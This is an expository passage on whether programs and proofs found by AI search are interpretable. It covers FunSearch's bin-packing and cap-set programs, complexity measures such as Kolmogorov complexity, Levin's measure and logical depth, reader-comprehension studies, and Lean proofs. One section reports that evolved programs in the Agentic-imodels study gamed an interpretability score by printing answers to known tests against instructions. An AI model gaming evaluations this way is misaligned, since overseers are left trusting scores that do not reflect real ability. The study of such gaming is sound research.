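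This is mistaken for the uniform data. Years before FunSearch, Drake, Swan and colleagues tested the same case, with bins of 150 and items from 20 to 100, in *Sparse, Continuous Policy Representations for Uniform Online Bin Packing*. Like c12, their rules scored a bin only by the space that would remain. An optimizer chose the scores at 15 evenly spaced points, and a formula filled in the values between them. The version that joined the points with straight lines filled bins to 99.26% of capacity on average over 100 sequences of 100,000 items, compared with 95.82% for BestFit, and used about 3.5% fewer bins.

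The idea behind Herrmann and Pallez's explanation is older still. Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, define a bin as closed when its remaining space is too small for any possible item. They evolved tables with a separate score for every combination of item size and free space, and these tables beat BestFit on small problems with a minimum item size. The best tables had a complicated, "spiky" structure that did not seem to match any simple formula. The bins in these problems held at most 40 units, so a simple two-threshold rule may work less well when there are only a few possible sizes.

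This earlier work contradicts Herrmann and Pallez's account of why the problem had no history, but it supports their conclusion about c12. Researchers already knew that a rule based on the remaining space could clearly beat BestFit on this data. Neither older study covers the Weibull data, where c14 made its largest gains.

In the supplement to their paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that all ten of their FunSearch runs on the Weibull data beat BestFit, with an average excess of 0.44% against BestFit's 3.90%. This is evidence that FunSearch is reliable, but it is also consistent with Herrmann and Pallez's suspicion that the problem was relatively easy once someone looked for a rule suited to the data.

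The dispute over interpretability is partly about what the word means. Romera-Paredes and colleagues' standard is that a program be clearer than a list of numbers, and c14 easily meets it. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit, and they answer no for c14 and EoH.

Their test is demanding, and BestFit might not pass it, because a reader also cannot tell from its short definition how well it will perform on a given distribution. A reader can also work out any single decision of c14 by hand. But someone who wants to use c14 on new data needs to know when it will work, and the benchmark shows how much a wrong guess can hurt performance.

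Herrmann and Pallez's own verdict has also become firmer. In their 2025 talk, they called the evolved rules "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable," whereas the paper states that c14 is not interpretable. The paper also notes that the problem is older than language models. A 2017 rule for scheduling parallel jobs, found with simulation and machine learning, ranks each job by log₁₀(*r*) × *n* + 870 × log₁₀(*s*), where *r* is the time the job arrives, *n* is the number of processors it needs and *s* is its size. People can read this formula and get some intuition from it, but it doesn't show why the constant is 870.

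Herrmann and Pallez also looked for papers that built on the ideas in the evolved rules. They found none, although 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper by October 2025 and 91 of those mentioned bin packing. Later program searches mostly tried to beat c14's score with another evolved formula. This suggests that readers learned little from the code, but few of the 91 papers studied bin packing.

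FunSearch deserves some credit for the ab-heuristics. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs, and they compare this knowledge to consulting an oracle. They also accept that their work resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues proposed, in which a program produces a solution and researchers look for useful features in it. They maintain that such a hint aids exploration but is not itself an insight. For the Weibull data, c14's most useful contribution may have been its score, which showed how far BestFit was from the best possible result.

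## Measuring simplicity: length, running time and compression

Herrmann and Pallez needed long study and many experiments to judge three short rules. A measure calculated from the solution would take much less work, and a program search could apply it to thousands of candidates. Length is a natural first measure to try. Mathematicians have had an exact theory of shortest descriptions since the 1960s, and some researchers now hope that compression can explain what makes a proof or program comprehensible.

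### The shortest program for an output

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If *U* is a fixed programming language and |*p*| is the length of a program *p* in bits, then

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. An object's complexity can never be much higher than its length, because a program can always store a copy of the object and print it. *Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that printing a string twice takes only a constant number of bits more than printing it once, since the program can use a loop.

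*From Philosophy to Program Size* (Chaitin, 2003) traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the modern theory, puts this as "Understanding is compression!" He calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language has the same output. This definition is based only on size, so unlike the usual sense of the word, it does not require the program to use any property of the problem that a reader could state.

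In general, nobody can prove that a program is elegant in Chaitin's sense. Suppose a mathematical theory is precise enough for an *N*-bit program to list all its theorems. A small routine can use this listing program to search the theorems until it finds a proof that some program larger than the routine and the listing program together is elegant. The routine then runs the elegant program and returns its output.

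If the routine succeeded, the combined program would have the same output as a larger, supposedly elegant program, which is a contradiction. So a theory that proves only true statements can never prove such a theorem. In his 1996 lecture *Elegant Lisp Programs*, Chaitin wrote the routine in a version of LISP, where it takes 410 characters. A theory of *N* characters therefore cannot prove that any LISP expression longer than *N* + 410 characters is elegant.

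The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular short program is elegant. But such a proof would have to show that every shorter program fails to produce the same output, including those that run for a long time with no sign of whether they will stop. Proving that a program is *not* elegant is easier, because one shorter program with the same output is enough. So in practice, the length of the shortest known program is only an upper limit on the output's complexity.

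### Why length needs a penalty for time

The cap set that FunSearch found in eight dimensions has 512 points, no three of them on a line. This Python program looks for such a set by brute force:

```
from itertools import combinations, product
points = product(range(3), repeat=8)
for s in combinations(points, 512):
    if all(any(sum(d) % 3 for d in zip(*t)) for t in combinations(s, 3)):
        print(s)
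        break
```

The program goes through every choice of 512 points, checks every group of three points within each choice, and prints the first set that contains no line. It has about 220 characters, or about 1,770 bits at 8 bits per character. Listing the 512 points takes far more. Each point has eight digits, and a digit with three possible values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the list needs 512 × 8 × 1.585 ≈ 6,490 bits.

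By length alone, the search program is much simpler than the list. But the program would probably never finish, because there are about 2^2587 ways to choose 512 points out of 6,561. A version that tried sets of every size could have to check 2^6561 of them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3^1600, or 2^2536, which is close to the number of sets with about 500 points. A reader also learns nothing about cap sets from the program beyond their definition.

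The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that takes running time into account. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. In bits, the formula is

*Kt*(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ time(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A program that takes twice as long must therefore be one bit shorter to score the same. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates the measure with a very short program that runs for a million years, but the penalty for such a program is small. At a billion steps per second, a million years is about 2^75 steps, which adds 75 bits to the score, equivalent to roughly nine characters of code.

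The penalty becomes large when the running time grows exponentially. If an answer takes *b* bits to write down, an exhaustive search may have to try 2^*b* candidates, which adds *b* bits to the length of the search program. By this measure, searching blindly is no simpler than writing down the answer, unless the search succeeds early. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes a range of alternative measures that weigh length and log running time differently, and others that count memory.

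Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable, because a computer can run all programs side by side and give each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that this method, called universal search, is impractical in its basic form because of huge constant factors. For example, a 1,000-bit program would get one step in every 2^1000.

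### Counting the bits in FunSearch's program

FunSearch's program should do well on Levin's measure, since it is fairly short and runs quickly. The priority function for the 512 points is about 30 lines long, or roughly 550 characters without comments or unnecessary spaces. The greedy skeleton adds about 250 characters if written compactly. Running the whole program takes a few million steps, which adds only about 22 bits to the measure.

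The result depends on how many bits each character costs. Plain text files normally use 8 bits per character. A compressor that already knew Python's keywords and common phrases might need only about 3. The list can also be much shorter, because the order of the points doesn't matter. One could number all the possible sets of 512 points and store only the number of the right one, which takes 2,587 bits plus about 230 characters of code to decode it. These are the approximate totals, including the logarithm of the running time:

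| Description | 8 bits per character | 3 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| List of digits, without decoding code | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Number of the set, with decoding code | 4,400 | 3,300 |
| Exhaustive search, at worst | 4,400 | 3,300 |
| FunSearch's function and skeleton | 6,400 | 2,400 |

At 8 bits per character, FunSearch's program ranks barely ahead of the plain list and behind exhaustive search. At 3 bits, it ranks clearly first. The order changes at about 4.5 bits per character, so the ranking depends on the encoding as well as the programs.

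A program's length also depends on which code is counted. The skeleton that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print calls a module, `utils_capset`, to list the points and check for lines. Counting that module makes their program longer, while leaving out the skeleton shortens it by about 250 characters. Comparing two priority functions that share a skeleton avoids this problem, because the shared code adds the same length to both.

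### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted to measure something different, which was how much computation it must have taken to produce an object. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls an object logically deep if it contains internal evidence of a long computation. A fossil is deep in this sense because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a version of the definition that is easy to write down:

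depth_*b*(*x*) = min { time(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *b* }

A string's logical depth is the shortest running time among programs that produce it and are at most *b* bits longer than the shortest such program. Bennett first considered using the running time of the shortest program itself, according to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). The extra *b* bits matter because a slightly longer program may be enormously faster.

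Bennett's preferred definition is based on all the programs that produce *x*. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a computer prints *x* and stops when its program consists of random bits, and let *P*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if *P*ₜ(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is less than 2^−*b*. When *b* is large, a computer that produces *x* from random bits almost always takes more than *t* steps.

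A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because a program can only store it and print it, which is fast too. The second million digits of π look random but may be deep. The known short programs for them do a lot of calculation, though nobody has proved that a short, fast program is impossible.

Depth could help explain why mathematicians have struggled to understand a machine's construction. If an object is deep, every program close to the minimum length takes a long time to run, so mathematicians should not expect to find a nearly minimal formula that gives the answer quickly. Such a formula may exist if the object is shallow. The definition relies on *K*(*x*), which nobody can calculate in general. For the 512 points, FunSearch's program shows only that the depth is at most a few million steps if *b* is large enough to allow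 a program of that length.

### Known concepts and repeated parts

Length is more useful for judging explanations when it includes the cost of their mistakes. The principle of minimum description length recommends the rule that minimizes

length of the rule + length of the data when the rule is known

A table of the sums 1 + 2 + … + *n* for *n* from 0 to 100 has 101 entries of up to 13 bits each, so it takes about 1,300 bits. The formula `n * (n + 1) // 2` takes 128 bits at 8 bits per character. If the table contained one misprint, the formula plus a correction could describe it in 148 bits, with 7 of the extra bits for the position and 13 for the wrong value. The correction would also show where the misprint is. A rule that needs a correction for nearly every entry doesn't save any space.

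*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) gives a reason from probability theory for trusting short rules. If two theories explain the data equally well and one is *n* bits shorter, a standard way of assigning prior probabilities favors the shorter one by a factor of 2^*n*, which is about 1,000 for a ten-bit difference.

People also bring a lot of existing knowledge to the programs and proofs they read. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, therefore suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. If a proof mentions groups or modular forms, only the mention would add to its size, because the definitions are already in the library. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, this replaces *K*(*x*) with *K*(*x* | *L*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given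 the library *L* as input.

An AI system can make a proof longer and harder to follow by repeating a pattern instead of defining it once. Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, and his thesis program searched code for known patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. Responding to complaints that proofs released by OpenAI gave no insight, he said he suspects that some AI proofs may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand.

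The cap set program has a repeated pattern of this kind, because its priority function tests each pair of mirror positions separately. The researchers introduced the term "reflections" for the number of matching pairs while explaining the 512 points. The term shortened their description and showed readers what to look for in the rest of the set.

Letovsky argues that elegance, symmetry and abstraction often reduce size, though he accepts that comprehensibility may involve other criteria. He also asks which library would best compress all known mathematics. Bengio and Whitammer had proposed a similar goal for an AI system that invents conjectures. In their view, a good collection of theorems is small, but many other provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. A theorem is useful if adding it to the collection lets many more statements be derived that quickly. Neither proposal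 comes with an experiment.

### Why human mathematics compresses so well

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) test a version of the idea in *Compression Is All You Need*. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of everything that follows from the axioms, and that it stands out because nested definitions compress it so well.

Their basic example is the way people write numbers. With only tally marks, 999,999 takes 999,999 marks. Adding five symbols, for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, reduces this to 54, nine of each of the six kinds. No number below a million needs more than 54, and each further symbol extends the range tenfold.

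This works because the order of tally marks doesn't matter. With two kinds of mark and no order, there are only *r* + 1 different collections of *r* marks. If the order matters, there are 2^*r* strings of length *r*, and a modest number of abbreviations cannot shorten most of them by much. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of abbreviations of each length grows only polynomially, the guaranteed saving is at most a constant factor. A saving that keeps growing would require exponentially many abbreviations, far more than people could remember.

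They then measured Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in the language Lean, as it stood in October 2025. It had about 464,000 entries by their count. For each entry, they calculated three quantities:

- the wrapped length, which is the number of words and symbols in the entry as people wrote it
- the unwrapped length, which is the number of basic symbols after replacing every defined term by its definition, again and again, until none is left
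- the depth, which is the number of layers of definitions beneath it (unrelated to Bennett's logical depth)

The median wrapped length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 at almost every depth, while the unwrapped length about doubled with each layer. The deepest entries had about 300 layers, and the largest, a result in algebraic geometry, unwrapped to about 10^104 symbols. Similar growth occurs if every definition uses the previous one twice. Each definition is then only two symbols long, but after 300 layers the full expansion has 2^300 symbols, or about 10^90.

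The measurements clearly show how nested definitions let people state enormous arguments in short steps, but they are weaker evidence that this pattern sets human mathematics apart. Aksenov and colleagues measured only Mathlib, and lengths should grow exponentially in almost any large library whose entries build on one another, including ordinary software. Their data records how often an entry refers to others but not in what order, so they infer whether order matters from the growth rates instead of testing it directly. They consider it an open problem to identify which entries play the role of the symbols for ten and a hundred.

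Naming repeated parts is a more limited kind of compression than Kolmogorov's. The digits of π, for example, have a short program but no known repeated pattern worth naming. Aksenov and colleagues expect that definitions would do little to shorten most of formal mathematics either. Their example is a proof that a complicated logical formula is false for every assignment of its variables. For typical formulas, the shortest such proofs are probably exponentially long, because they essentially have to check every assignment.

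Aksenov and colleagues also suggest using compression to find interesting theorems. One of their measures divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, which favors theorems that are easy to state but hard to prove. They show that a theorem can score high on this measure even if few people would find it very interesting. One example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. A short phrase can specify an unimaginably large *k*, but any proof of the theorem must have at least about √*k* symbols, so the ratio is enormous.

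To address this, they propose combining compression with a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, so a theorem scores higher if other important results depend on it. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, likewise suggest that an AI mathematician could rank its discoveries by how much they compress other proofs, but they want independent checks on the choice, including evaluation by people.

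### Short programs that people cannot read

The shortest program for an output may be almost impossible to read. If it contained a pattern that allowed much further compression, the compressed version and a small routine to unpack and run it would together form a shorter program with the same output, which is a contradiction. The shortest program is therefore nearly indistinguishable from random bits. It has no room for the descriptive names, comments or repeated phrases that help people read code.

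Ordinary programs have the same problem in a milder form. The bin packing rule c14 is shorter than c12, but c12 is much easier to explain. Of two FunSearch functions for admissible sets, the longer one showed the sets' symmetry more clearly.

A score also depends on the programming language. If one language can run programs written in another, switching between them changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the translator, which is a constant. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++. Theorists can ignore this constant when they study ever longer strings, but it is far too large to ignore for programs like FunSearch's. Even Chaitin's small versions of LISP take several hundred lines. At 30 characters per line, 500 lines would take 120,000 bits, compared with 2,400 to 6,400 for the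 cap set program.

The choice of library has an even more direct effect. A typical call to SciPy's SLSQP optimizer is about 45 characters long, or 360 bits. If it runs for 100 seconds at a billion steps per second, Levin's measure adds only 37 bits for the running time. The 78 numbers that describe a packing of 26 circles would take about 2,600 bits at ten decimal places each. By this measure, the optimizer call looks like an excellent explanation of the packing, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the circles fit.

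Counting the library's code would increase the measured length of the call, but it would do the same to calls that help a reader, such as `sort` or a determinant. A similar problem arises in Mathlib with tactics, commands that make Lean fill in steps of a proof automatically. Aksenov and colleagues count a tactic as one symbol however much work it does, because counting everything it generates would make some entries look long without adding mathematical content. One abbreviation in Mathlib is seven symbols long and unwraps to about 10^48. A large ratio like this shows that a short text stands for a much longer one, but it doesn't distinguish a name for a concept that mathematicians understand well from a call to an automatic procedure, since the two can have the same length.

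## Testing what a reader can do with a program

Researchers can test a program's interpretability by giving it to readers and seeing what they can do with it, whereas a length measure uses only the program's text. People who use program search often skip this test because they assume that code is interpretable by nature. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) evolve programs that estimate population density from satellite images, and call such programs interpretable by construction because people can read them. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) makes the same claim for evolved control programs and mentions user studies only as something that could help.

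Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network can also be written as a program, so code alone cannot guarantee interpretability.

### Predicting, explaining, rebuilding and adapting

Herrmann and Pallez call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, a definition that comes from *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). Testing this requires measuring how often users predict correctly and how long they take.

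Kim and colleagues tested how well people could sort animal photographs into groups. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants chose which one a new picture belonged to. They were most accurate when they saw typical examples of each group along with some unusual ones, getting 87.5% right and taking 1.37 minutes per question. With typical examples alone, they got 75% right but took only 1.04 minutes. The study had just four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in a talk about the paper.

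"Results" can also mean different things. Kim's participants predicted single answers, whereas Herrmann and Pallez applied the definition to a rule's overall performance. Under the first meaning, the bin packing rule c14 meets only part of the definition, because a reader can predict its choices correctly but not efficiently. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people what a formula would output and also tested a third kind of prediction, how the output would behave as one variable moved through a range.

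It helps to separate four tests of a reader:

- **Predict:** work out what the program will do with a given input.
- **Explain:** say why the program does well.
- **Rebuild:** write a program that behaves the same way, using only an explanation of the original.
- **Adapt:** use the idea in a case the program does not cover.

Someone who has memorized the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers can predict its output and tell a friend how to rebuild the formula. But they need the pairing argument to explain why the formula works or to adapt it to other sums.

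### Rebuilding a program from a description

Bashir and colleagues turned the rebuilding test into an automatic score. They designed it for policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation, such as a move in a game. Separate copies of the language model GPT-4 do the reading and writing:

1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes a plain-language explanation, which may include numbers but no line-by-line instructions or programming jargon.
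2. A verifier checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five programs.
4. The researchers run all five, compare their behavior with the original's, and keep the best match.

For a set of *n* programs, the score is the average

(1/*n*) Σ *B*(*p*, *R*(*E*(*p*)))

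where *E*(*p*) is the explanation of program *p*, *R* turns an explanation back into a program, and *B* measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The restrictions on the explainer matter because it could otherwise dictate a neural network weight by weight, and the reconstructor could copy it.

Bashir and colleagues first tested the score on ten familiar tasks, such as sorting, computing factorials and playing tic-tac-toe. Each task had a plain C program and a deliberately obscure one that had won a contest for such code. The system rebuilt all ten plain programs and none of the obscure ones. For a program that lists subsets, the explanation of the plain version described choosing some items from a list without taking all of them. The explanation of the obscure version described items that switch from "normal" to "greater than normal" and did not mention choosing.

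They then took 20 machine-made policies and ten human-written ones for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and added useless lines that did not change how the policies played. The table gives the percentage of game situations in which the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

| Policies | Original code | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
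| Written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The drop for the machine-made policies is large. With enough clutter, the explanation did no better by this measure than another policy picked at random from the same set, which matched 73.3% of the actions.

This is good evidence that the score detects clutter, but clutter is only one reason code can be hard to understand. An explainer could put c14's short formula into words, and a reconstructor could rebuild it perfectly, even if neither could explain why it saves bins. The validation also involved no people and relied on the assumption that obfuscated programs are less interpretable. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

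The test is even easier to pass when the task is familiar. If the explainer recognizes that a program computes factorials and says so, the reconstructor can write its own version from memory. A lookup table of sums would probably pass too, since the reconstructor needs only the description "it adds up the first *n* whole numbers, for *n* up to 100."

A rebuilt program can also match the original when the explanation is incomplete. In one machine-made policy, the instruction to train worker units was inside a nested loop, which gave this task priority over everything else. The explanation omitted the priority, and the rebuilt policy had the instruction in the outer loop. Both policies behaved identically by all the measures, because early in the game the player cannot yet spend resources on anything else.

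### When a language model is the reader

Bashir and colleagues warned against using their score as a search target, because the system might learn to ignore the restrictions on explanations. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a related score as a target, and some of the resulting programs cheated.

In a search by Singh and colleagues, a coding agent kept rewriting a program that fits a predictive model to a table of data and prints a description of that model. A language model then read only the printed text and answered questions about it. For example, if the text is *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01, a question might ask for the prediction when *x*₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0, which is 5.97. The researchers wrote 200 tests, used 43 during the search and held back 157.

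Some evolved programs did well on the 43 known tests and much worse on the held-back tests. The researchers inspected these programs and found that many printed the answers to the known tests, although the prompt had forbidden this. Most programs did generalize. HingeEBM, for example, passed 71% of the held-back tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, a neural network that passed 17%. But HingeEBM prints a simplified version of the equation it uses to make predictions, so someone who reads the printed equation understands an approximation of the program.

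A model can also pass a prediction test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, including their mistakes. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. With no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behavior, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They probably solved the task themselves and often made the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly.

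One remedy is to replace meaningful answers such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0," so that the reader has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that even with these labels, an "explanation" revealing only that Class_0 meant "surgeon" beat every real method they tested. They recommend including such an uninformative explanation as a baseline and using several different models as readers.

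As a control, Bashir and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write good MicroRTS policies without any explanation of the originals. These policies had the same match results as the originals 42% of the time, compared with 84% for policies rebuilt from the explanations, so the explanations did carry information about the originals.

A model may fail the test because it reads code poorly, even if the program is clear. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether language models could work out the output of code and then recover the input from that output. The models were often inconsistent, even after extra training and with more elaborate prompts. A stronger model than GPT-4 might well rebuild some of the contest programs, and their scores would then rise even though the code had not changed.

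*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) uses the same loop of describing and rebuilding to grade models instead of programs. It notes that a model could get a perfect score by copying, which Bashir's verifier is meant to prevent.

### Whether complexity metrics predict comprehension

Software engineers have long wanted to predict from the code alone how hard it will be for people to understand. One of the oldest metrics is McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. For simple code, this is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The bin packing rule c12 scores each bin with a chain of ten tests, which gives that part of the code a complexity of 11. c14 has no branches or loops, so its complexity is 1. The metric therefore wrongly ranks c14 as much simpler than c12, as a line count also does.

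Much of the evidence on human readers comes from two experiments. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) reanalyze both in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*. In the first, Buse and Weimer asked 121 students to rate the readability of 100 short extracts of Java code. Buse and Weimer chose extracts with little context or algorithmic difficulty, so the ratings mostly reflect surface features. In the second, Scalabrino and colleagues gave 50 whole Java methods, averaging 38 lines, to 50 students and 13 professional developers. They said whether they understood each method and then answered three questions about it.

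Scalabrino's group tested 121 metrics, and none correlated significantly with comprehension, according to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020). The literature review in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reports similar findings from most studies, but also cites one analysis that used different statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation.

People are not very good judges of their own understanding either. In Scalabrino's data, participants said they understood a method in 304 of 440 cases, but in 227 of those they got at least one of the three questions wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested explanations of machine-learning models and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them anticipate what the model would do. Asking people whether a program seems clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing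 whether they understand it.

De Silva and colleagues trained ten kinds of predictive model on the two datasets. When predicting how comprehensible a single piece of code was, the models often did no better than guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. They did much better at predicting which of two pieces was easier to understand, or whether the two were about equal. They beat the simple baselines in 96.8% of the setups when each piece's ratings were averaged over many readers, but predicting individual developers' judgments was harder.

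A program search could use such comparisons to choose between two programs with the same score. But the training data comes mainly from students reading everyday Java, so the search would favor code that is easy to follow, even if that code contains no idea worth learning.

### People reading AI-written code

Code from language models is about as readable overall as code written by people but has different kinds of readability problems, according to *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026). Several recent experiments have tested how well people understand the models' code.

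Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 beginning programmers a description of a task and a function that a language model had written for it. The students predicted what the function should return and then what it would actually return. One task was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "ab" and "ca" should become "ac" and "ba." One of the functions reversed every word again after sorting and returned "ca" and "ab." A reader who trusts the description will miss the second reversal. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to unfamiliar Python syntax and too much trust in the machine.

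More experienced readers have trouble too. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line stating something that must be true when the program reaches it. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases.

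Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared three kinds of code in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with the help of a language model, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The experimenter then planted errors in both of the participant's programs and in a finished solution to the third task. The times in this table are estimates adjusted for differences between tasks and participants:

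| Code | Errors found | Seconds per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

Participants understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code that was new to them. Studying an evolved program is more like reading new code, and there may be no one who can explain what each part is for.

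Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Someone can notice that a plus has become a minus without knowing why the plus was there. Understanding less also added little time in these short tasks. Participants spent about half a minute longer looking for errors, after the language model had saved them about ten minutes of programming.

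People can produce working code without understanding it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), graduate students who worked on existing software with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2, but understood the code no better. Few experiments test whether readers can adapt a program. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, in which developers who let the AI steer them struggled to transfer what they had learned to another task.

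### Where the tests disagree

A program can pass one test easily and fail another. These are rough judgments for four of the programs discussed earlier:

| Program | Predict | Explain | Rebuild | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of sums up to *n* = 100 | Easy | No | Easy | No |
| Circle packing with SLSQP | Hard | Only in general terms | Easy | Easy |
| c14 | Slow | Only in part, after experiments | Probably | No |
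| Bin packing with two thresholds | Easy | Yes | Easy | Yes |

Kim's definition is too weak on its own for mathematics, because the table of sums satisfies it perfectly and is still opaque. The definition suits someone who operates a system and needs to know what it will do next.

The packing program gives nearly the opposite results. Its output is hard to predict, but a reader can easily rebuild the program from the description "start with a rough grid and call an optimizer," and can adapt it to triangles or hexagons by changing the constraints. The adaptation works because the optimizer is general, so it does not prove that the reader has learned anything about circles.

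All four results also depend on who is reading. In Oertel's experiment, each extra point of self-rated coding skill on a five-point scale was associated with 37% less time per error. Bashir and colleagues note that a language model may have far more information about strategy games than the beginners a policy is supposed to teach, which would make its score too high. The model may also have less information than the intended readers if the program is written in an unusual language. Anyone who claims that a program is interpretable therefore needs to specify the reader.

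Readers may also accept a fluent explanation without checking the code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) showed 173 programmers AI-written solutions, with or without AI-written comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own solutions resembled the AI's. The comments made a significant difference to this resemblance, regardless of the programmers' experience.

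The rebuilding test can reveal a false description of what a program does if the mistake changes the rebuilt program's behavior on the inputs tested. An explanation of why the program does well needs a separate check, because the reconstructor can reproduce the program's behavior without it. That check requires testing a new prediction, as Herrmann and Pallez did by running c12 on short sequences of items.

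## Machine-written proofs: hidden steps and the dispute over understanding

A computer can check every step of a formal proof and confirm that the proof is correct before anyone can explain why it works. AI systems now write many formal proofs. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of these systems released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians are still trying to understand why it works.

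### How a proof can be a program

Most of these proofs are written in Lean, which treats a mathematical statement as a description of a kind of program, and a proof of the statement as a program of that kind. For example, a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" is a function that takes a proof of *A* and returns a proof of *B*. Lean checks a proof by verifying that every function receives the kind of input it needs and returns the kind of output its description specifies. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

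People rarely write these programs directly. They write tactics, commands from which Lean builds the program. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a small example, shown here with different names:

```
theorem small (x y z : Nat) (h : x ≤ y) (k : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have m : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans h k
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le m
```

The theorem states that if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z* + 1. The line beginning with `have` proves an intermediate claim, *x* ≤ *z*, and names it `m`. The last line uses `m` and the fact that a number no larger than *z* is also no larger than *z* + 1. Lean turns these lines into a single program, the proof term. A small, trusted part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof term, not the tactics.

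The automated tactic `omega`, which settles statements about whole numbers and inequalities, could replace both lines of this proof. One way to prove the theorem is to assume that it is false, so that *z* + 2 ≤ *x*. Adding this to *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z* gives *x* + *y* + *z* + 2 ≤ *x* + *y* + *z*, which is impossible. The tactic searches for a contradiction of this kind and writes it into the proof term as a certificate for the kernel to check.

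A person can find the right combination of three inequalities at a glance, and although the search may be long when there are thirty, the file still contains only the word `omega`. Calling `omega` is safer than calling an optimizer like SLSQP, because a failed search cannot produce a false theorem. But the call hides which facts the proof needed and how it combined them. A reader can inspect the certificate to find out, though certificates are often long and repetitive.

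### Removing the intermediate claims

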